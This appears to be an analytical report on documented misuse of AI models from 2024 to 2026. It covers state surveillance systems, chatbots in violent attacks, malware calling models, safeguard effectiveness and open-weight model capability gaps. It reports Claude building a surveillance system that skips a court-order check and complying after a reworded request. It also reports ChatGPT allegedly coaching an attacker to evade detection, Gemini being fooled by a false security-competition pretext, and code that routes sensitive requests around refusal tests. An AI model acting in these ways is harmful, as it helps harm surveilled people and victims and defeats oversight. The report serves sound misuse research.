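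### Surveillance by smaller teams

Klein told Axios that AI was making government surveillance of dissidents cheaper and more efficient but wasn't changing whom governments target, The Next Web reported. The clearest example of cheaper surveillance is from Mali, where a single consultant used Claude as the main engineer for a national monitoring system called Lakana 360.

Lakana 360 covers all three of Mali's mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls for the state intelligence service. It can also produce a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had Claude build the system without that check. The system runs on the agency's own machines with local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant.

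Two Iranian security units used 16 Claude accounts to build surveillance tools. One tool, a browser extension disguised as a guide to prayer times, collected people's social media identities. Both units fed data into a central system, where a person's file listed their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab marked "action". Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but helped with many of the tools, which looked more like ordinary software.

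In China, a religious affairs office used Claude to write dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong members and Taiwanese Christians. According to Anthropic, the work had once required many teams of analysts, and the office now produced thousands of investigations a month. A state security bureau asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver and details of other events abroad.

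In another Chinese operation, the operator used Claude to try to recruit people in Syria who could report on Uyghur military units. The operator spoke no Arabic and apparently couldn't have done this alone. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect, translated replies as they arrived and checked whether the deception was convincing. It declined several of the most serious requests. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone agreed to become an informant.

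The numbers in these cases measure very different things:

| Operation | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Lakana 360 in Mali | About 25 million | SIM cards within the system's reach |
| Iranian security unit | 6,388 | People the unit claimed to have profiled in one year |
| Iran-linked profiling tool | Hundreds | People in Israel and the Jewish diaspora |
| Iranian analysis of 155,216 tweets | 39 | Opposition and diaspora accounts singled out |
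| Chinese police academy student | 10 | Private citizens named for "control" |

The figure for Mali is the largest but the weakest measure of harm to individuals, because one person can own several SIM cards and the intelligence service may never look at most of the records. The ten Chinese citizens were probably each in more danger than most people in the Malian records, since "control" could mean close monitoring, coercive questioning or being stopped from filing a complaint. Anthropic doesn't report what happened to any of the ten.

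Claude first refused to produce the report that named the ten citizens, then complied after the student changed the request. It also helped single out the 39 Iranian accounts. Officials decided what kind of person to look for, but Claude's answers influenced which individuals they noticed. In GTG-1002, a much more automated hacking campaign, people picked every target. AI had more influence over who might be harmed in some of these cases than in GTG-1002, though officials still carried out any arrests or interrogations.

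In October 2025 OpenAI reported similar requests from accounts with suspected links to Chinese government bodies, whose users wanted proposals for tools to monitor social media. OpenAI says that people who misuse its models typically combine them with older tools. Lakana 360 also fits this pattern, since Claude wrote the software but the data came from the phone networks.

### Chatbots in planned attacks

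Most of the evidence about planned violence comes from police and courts, who usually examine a suspect's conversations with a chatbot only after an attack. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US soldier, caused an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel and killed himself. Seven other people had minor injuries. Las Vegas police said he had used ChatGPT to research explosives and ammunition, according to The Express Tribune's *Generative AI Linked to Vegas Hotel Blast* (2025). He was a member of the special forces, so he may well have known much of this already or been able to find it elsewhere.

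In May 2025 a 16-year-old stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, after spending months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot, ASIS International reported. Israeli prosecutors charged a teenager with attempting a stabbing at a police station in Tira, and he had consulted ChatGPT beforehand, according to the AI Incident Database. Neither attack needed much technical skill, so better technical answers from a chatbot would probably have added little.

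A man arrested for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks in New York in June 2025 claimed that he had "used AI" to help make it. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, says it is hard to determine AI's specific impact in the Las Vegas, Pirkkala and New York cases.

Much more detail is available about the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, on 10 February 2026. Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home and six people at a school, then killed herself. Survivors, victims' relatives and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI. A complaint they filed in December quotes her conversations with ChatGPT.

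The complaint alleges that ChatGPT engaged with the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies for more than a year and gave her advice on weapons and timing, according to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026). CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026), citing the court documents, reported that she had played out the scenario dozens of times in these conversations. The plaintiffs chose which passages to quote, so those passages may not be typical of the full logs.

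OpenAI had closed her account eight months before the attack because she was discussing gun violence, but she continued on another account. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT then coached her on how to avoid detection. If so, this may have been ChatGPT's most important practical contribution, since detection had interrupted her before. But detecting her again might have achieved little unless OpenAI had also told the police, which it hadn't done the first time. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not telling them.

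US prosecutors allege that Van Rootselaar also had help from a woman in Washington state, whom they have charged with conspiracy. They say the woman advised Van Rootselaar for months and agreed to livestream the attack and not to call the police. Even with the chat logs, it is hard to tell how much the chatbot added to the woman's alleged help.

The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how much fame an attack would bring her. GNET asks whether a chatbot can shape a person's grievances and intentions even when no extremist is directing it. If it can, "who chose the goal" no longer has a simple answer, and an attack may be partly misuse and partly a failure of the model. This kind of influence doesn't require a frontier model. Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him at Windsor Castle in 2021, had talked to a much less capable chatbot, which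 he considered his girlfriend, about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth.

Organised groups seem to want more practical help. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both main factions had used AI for weapons support, planning, security and reviews of past missions. One former fighter told her, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy", quoted in Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

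If that fighter was right, AI helped Boko Haram more than it helped most of the lone attackers, because it assisted with work in which a mistake could be fatal. But the fighters were describing their own past, and accounts from 27 people can't establish how common AI use was across the group. Without the chatbots' answers, outsiders also can't check whether the advice was accurate or made any attack deadlier.

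The organisation Tech Against Terrorism has counted more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. *Guardrails Under Test*, which gives these figures, also notes that prosecutions lag months or years behind the conduct, so the total for recent models is probably incomplete. The death count covers attacks where someone used AI, whether or not AI is known to have caused the deaths. Full chat logs could help clarify AI's role by showing whether an attacker's plan changed after the chatbot answered.

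## Which model generation was used in each case

Published accounts of misuse often name an AI product without naming the exact model. *AI Hacking Incidents* names a model in 119 of 289 cases, or 41 percent. Many of the site's case titles mention only ChatGPT or Gemini, names that each cover several model generations.

In the table below, a dash means the published account doesn't give the information. Most misuse dates mark when somebody found or reported the activity, so the time between a model's release and its first misuse may have been shorter than the lag shown.

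| Case | Model | Released | Misuse | Lag | AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five state-linked hacking groups | – (ChatGPT) | – | Reported February 2024 | – | Assistant |
| PROMPTFLUX malware | Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | June 2025 | 13 months | Assistant, unfinished |
| PROMPTSTEAL malware | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | November 2024 | June 2025 | 7 months | Close to an assistant |
| GTG-2002, extortion | – (Claude Code) | – | Summer 2025 | – | Operator |
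| GTG-1002, spying | – (Claude Code) | – | September 2025 | – | Operator |
| PROMPTSPY malware | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | July 2025 | By May 2026 | Up to 10 months | Operator |
| GTG-50029, the hacktivist | – (Claude) | – | Spring 2026 | – | Possibly primary actor in places |
| Bird flu research | Claude Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | May 2025, October 2025 | May 2026 | 12 and 7 months | Assistant |
| Poxvirus grant application | Claude Opus 5 | – | By August 2026 | – | Assistant |
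| Alibaba's copying of Claude | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | February 2026 (4.6) | May to July 2026 | 3 to 5 months (4.6) | Source of training data |

The table includes the two biology cases even though they may not be misuse.

The missing model names are most frustrating for the 2025 Claude Code campaigns, because Claude Code can run different models. In mid-September, GTG-1002 could have used any model from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, to Claude Opus 4.1, released in August. The model had therefore been out for between about six weeks and almost seven months.

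Anthropic is hardly more precise about the 2026 hacking cases, saying only that the attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are its small, medium and large classes. During the nine months those cases cover, "Opus" could have meant any of at least five versions, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.

The model generation is easier to identify in malware cases because the program has to specify which model to use, though the exact version can still change. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that PROMPTFLUX always requested the latest stable release of Gemini 1.5 Flash, so Google could have upgraded the model without any change to the malware.

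All three malware programs used small or open-weight models. PROMPTSTEAL only needed a model to turn fixed requests into commands, and PROMPTSPY needed one to choose the next tap on a phone. A frontier model would probably have cost more without doing these jobs much better. But these cases don't show that attackers generally prefer weaker models, because an agent running on an attacker's own computer doesn't leave the model's name behind for the victim to find.

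Some cases involve several models. In the dating-app network, Anthropic found that Claude held the conversations, a small model from another company suggested replies for the human workers, and a third model edited the profile pictures.

Users can also be wrong about which model they are using. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, most of them to Opus. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese army, was analysing camera footage of a person under surveillance. The customer thought they were using Moonshot's own Kimi model, and an investigator who found the customer's files would have thought so too.

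### What else changed between generations

The state-linked hackers used AI for assistance in early 2024, and two years later AI may have done most of the work in parts of the hacktivist's attacks. Better models probably explain some of this change, since newer models complete attacks in controlled tests that older ones can't. But scaffolding, safeguards, the number of users and investigators' ability to detect misuse also changed in the same period.

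Suppose that the model stays exactly the same for two years and everything else changes:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who use AI | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share with scaffolding for autonomous attacks | 10% | 30% |
| Share of those who succeed | 20% | 20% |
| Share of successes that investigators find | 10% | 20% |
| Published cases of autonomous attacks | 2 | 24 |

Published cases rise twelvefold, although the model is no better at hacking. If a famous new model also happened to be released in the second year, many people would blame it for the increase.

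Scaffolding is the hardest of these changes to separate from the model, because both affect what an agent can do. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had experimented with an add-on for Claude Code that drew on more than 85,000 real software flaws and could help a model find flaws it would otherwise miss. Another attacker, probably linked to China, gave an agent a lasting memory of the systems it was exploring, so it could choose its next tool on its own. These additions could have made either attacker more dangerous without a new model.

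Attackers also learn how to get more out of the model they have. Gemini refused to help one China-linked attacker with a system they had broken into, but helped when the attacker claimed to be taking part in a security competition. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the attacker then used the same claim for other work. This attacker's records might show AI contributing much more in the last week than in the first, even with the same version of Gemini throughout.

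A new model may be much better at hacking than the old one and still give attackers less help, because its safeguards make it refuse more of their requests. A comparison of actual misuse therefore measures the model and its safeguards together, unlike a test with the safeguards off, which measures only the model.

### Two biologists, two generations

The bird flu researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which provided weeks of mainly clerical help. In the poxvirus case, Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the doses and the plans for what to do if an experiment failed.

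Anthropic's filters had blocked the bird flu work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4, which was a year old but still available for this work. The choice is therefore not evidence that the researcher preferred it.

The contrast fits Anthropic's view that Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 could not do expert-level biology research. It is weaker evidence of how much better Opus 5 is, because the two people asked for different things. Analysing laboratory data takes weeks with any model, while any recent model can write a long document quickly. Anthropic also didn't report whether the application was good or whether anyone funded it. A fairer test would have both generations draft the same application, with experts grading the drafts blind.

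The bird flu case nearly allowed a better comparison. The researcher switched from Sonnet 4 to Haiku 4.5 because Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, so the model changed while the person and project stayed the same. But Anthropic published a single uplift estimate for both models. Haiku 4.5 is also from a smaller model class, so it may not have been much more capable than Sonnet 4, even though it was newer.

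It is also uncertain who was behind the poxvirus application. The account belonged to a reseller whose dozen or more unrelated customers sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days. An analyst who mistook them for one person could easily credit Opus 5 with the wide range of interests in the messages.

### Why Anthropic found no misuse on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic found that only one of its misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involved Fable or Mythos, its strongest classes of model. That case was illicit distillation, in which a company secretly collects a model's answers to train its own. The company was apparently China's Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, which tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities.

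Restricted access is the simplest explanation for Mythos's absence from these cases. The public can't use it, and Anthropic saw no attempts to distil it. GTG-50020 never gained access to the unreleased Claude model it wanted.

Fable is available to the public, so its clean record needs another explanation, and the best supported one is its safeguards. Anthropic reports that they degraded Zhipu's attempts until it gave up on Fable. Zhipu's employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Zhipu had skilled staff and hundreds of fraudulent accounts, so a lone criminal would probably have found Fable at least as frustrating.

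However, people had also had little time to misuse Fable. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) dates Fable 5's release to 9 June 2026, so the model was public for less than a third of the period that Anthropic's cases cover. Investigators also need time to notice and trace an operation. If each of 20 cases had a one-in-ten chance of involving Fable, there would be about a 12 percent chance that none of them would involve it, even if its safeguards had no effect.

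Anthropic may also have missed some misuse. Stronger filters should make it easier to notice people who trigger them, but anyone who gets past the filters may also go unnoticed by investigators. Anthropic has agreements with some business customers not to store their conversations. The platform that gave scientists access to Claude for the chikungunya work used such a service, which Anthropic says hid the content. Anthropic doesn't say how much of Fable's use is hidden this way.

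Figures from outside the company are inconclusive. The research group Epoch AI found that cyber incidents had stayed flat since Fable 5 came out, according to a link in Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That would fit with Fable having given attackers little help, but attackers could also have changed their methods without changing the total. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September.

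Safeguards and a short time on the market are enough to explain Fable's record, and restricted access is enough to explain Mythos's. The next set of cases will be a better test because Fable will have been public for longer. It would also help if Anthropic published how many people it blocked on each model, to distinguish models that people tried and failed to misuse from models they ignored.

Even if the safeguards had worked perfectly, some of the misuse would have moved to other models. Zhipu chose other models. The chikungunya platform fell back to other models automatically, and before each release its developer ran a test that failed if a sensitive request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developer had described as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

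### How far behind open-weight models are

People who can't get what they want from Fable may turn to an open-weight model. Estimates of how far these models trail the frontier differ partly because researchers measure the gap differently. One method measures the time from the release of the first equally good closed model to the release of the open-weight model. Another measures from the closed model's release to today, so the gap grows every day until a better open-weight model appears.

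AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, uses the first method. It estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by 4 months on narrow tasks and 7 months on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Its estimate for most of 2025 was 6 to 10 months.

Epoch AI used the second method in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model at hacking, was about six to seven months behind the best closed models. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores are based on only a few tests.

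The two estimates are closer than they seem. GLM-5.3 came out in August, five months after GPT-5.4 and four months after GPT-5.5, so the first method would give a gap of four to five months.

| Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Ability | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Simulated company network | Under 7 months |
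| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | Hacking index | 4 to 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Three simulated networks | 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | General ability | 64 days |

The last row comes from Raschka, who compared scores on a general index. Open-weight models seem further behind in hacking than in general ability, though the tests are too different to say by how much. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

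Price may matter to attackers as much as the gap does. AISI calculated that a long attempt on a simulated network would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did worse on the network than the others, but an attacker who can tolerate failed attempts could make about 70 with it for the price of one with Opus.

Distillation may help keep the gap small. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu built hacking challenges and collected answers to them from another American company's model, mostly using Opus 4.6 to grade the results. Abilities copied this way come without the original model's safeguards. Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, has published no estimate of how much of GLM-5.3's skill came from copying, so the size of this effect is unknown.

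### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

Developers of open-weight models can't monitor or ban users, but they can decide what a model learns. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, compared with 33 percent for its predecessor.

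The removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. Much of hacking is ordinary programming and problem-solving, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. Someone with the weights could also train the removed material back into the model.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, although neither model completed AISI's hardest one. Anthropic had kept Mythos 5 from the general public, but five months after Mythos 5 was released, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Restricting access gave defenders a head start. During a similar one, trusted users of Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

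### Misuse that no developer can see

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic and have a commercial reason to criticise a competitor, but they also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple techniques bypassed those safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time and never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. AISI, which sells no models, had also found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro hardly hindered its testing.

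Such a model can already write working attacks by itself. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model turned them into attacks that worked against six recent releases. Google later found criminals using exploit_agent for a similar purpose, with frontier models doing part of the work. The Firefox experiment suggests that criminals could do this without frontier models, in which case no AI company would have a record of it.

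This makes a decline in reported misuse hard to interpret. Suppose 100 criminals use a closed model and its developer catches 20 of them. If better safeguards drive half of them to open-weight models on private machines, the developer will catch about 10. Reported cases will have halved, though all 100 criminals are still at work. Those who moved may do less damage with a weaker model, but nobody can measure that from the developer's records.

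The same shift would distort any comparison between generations. Developers would mostly see misuse of older or less protected closed models, as Anthropic did in 2026, so the newest models would look safest. Some months later, people would be able to run open-weight models with the same abilities on their own machines. If the gap stays at four to seven months, open-weight models could match GPT-6 Astra at hacking in the first half of 2027. AISI cautioned in July that its estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models had made that spring, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has since come close to doing so.

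Defenders benefit from these models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. The article also gives the counterargument that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

Using an open-weight model doesn't always hide the user. PROMPTSTEAL used one but sent its requests through Hugging Face, probably with stolen access tokens, so a company other than the model's developer could have seen them. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, and many criminals will rent it or break into somebody else's. Hosting companies and cloud providers could publish cases as AI developers do, although they would have to look for misuse among customers who often chose an open-weight model for privacy.
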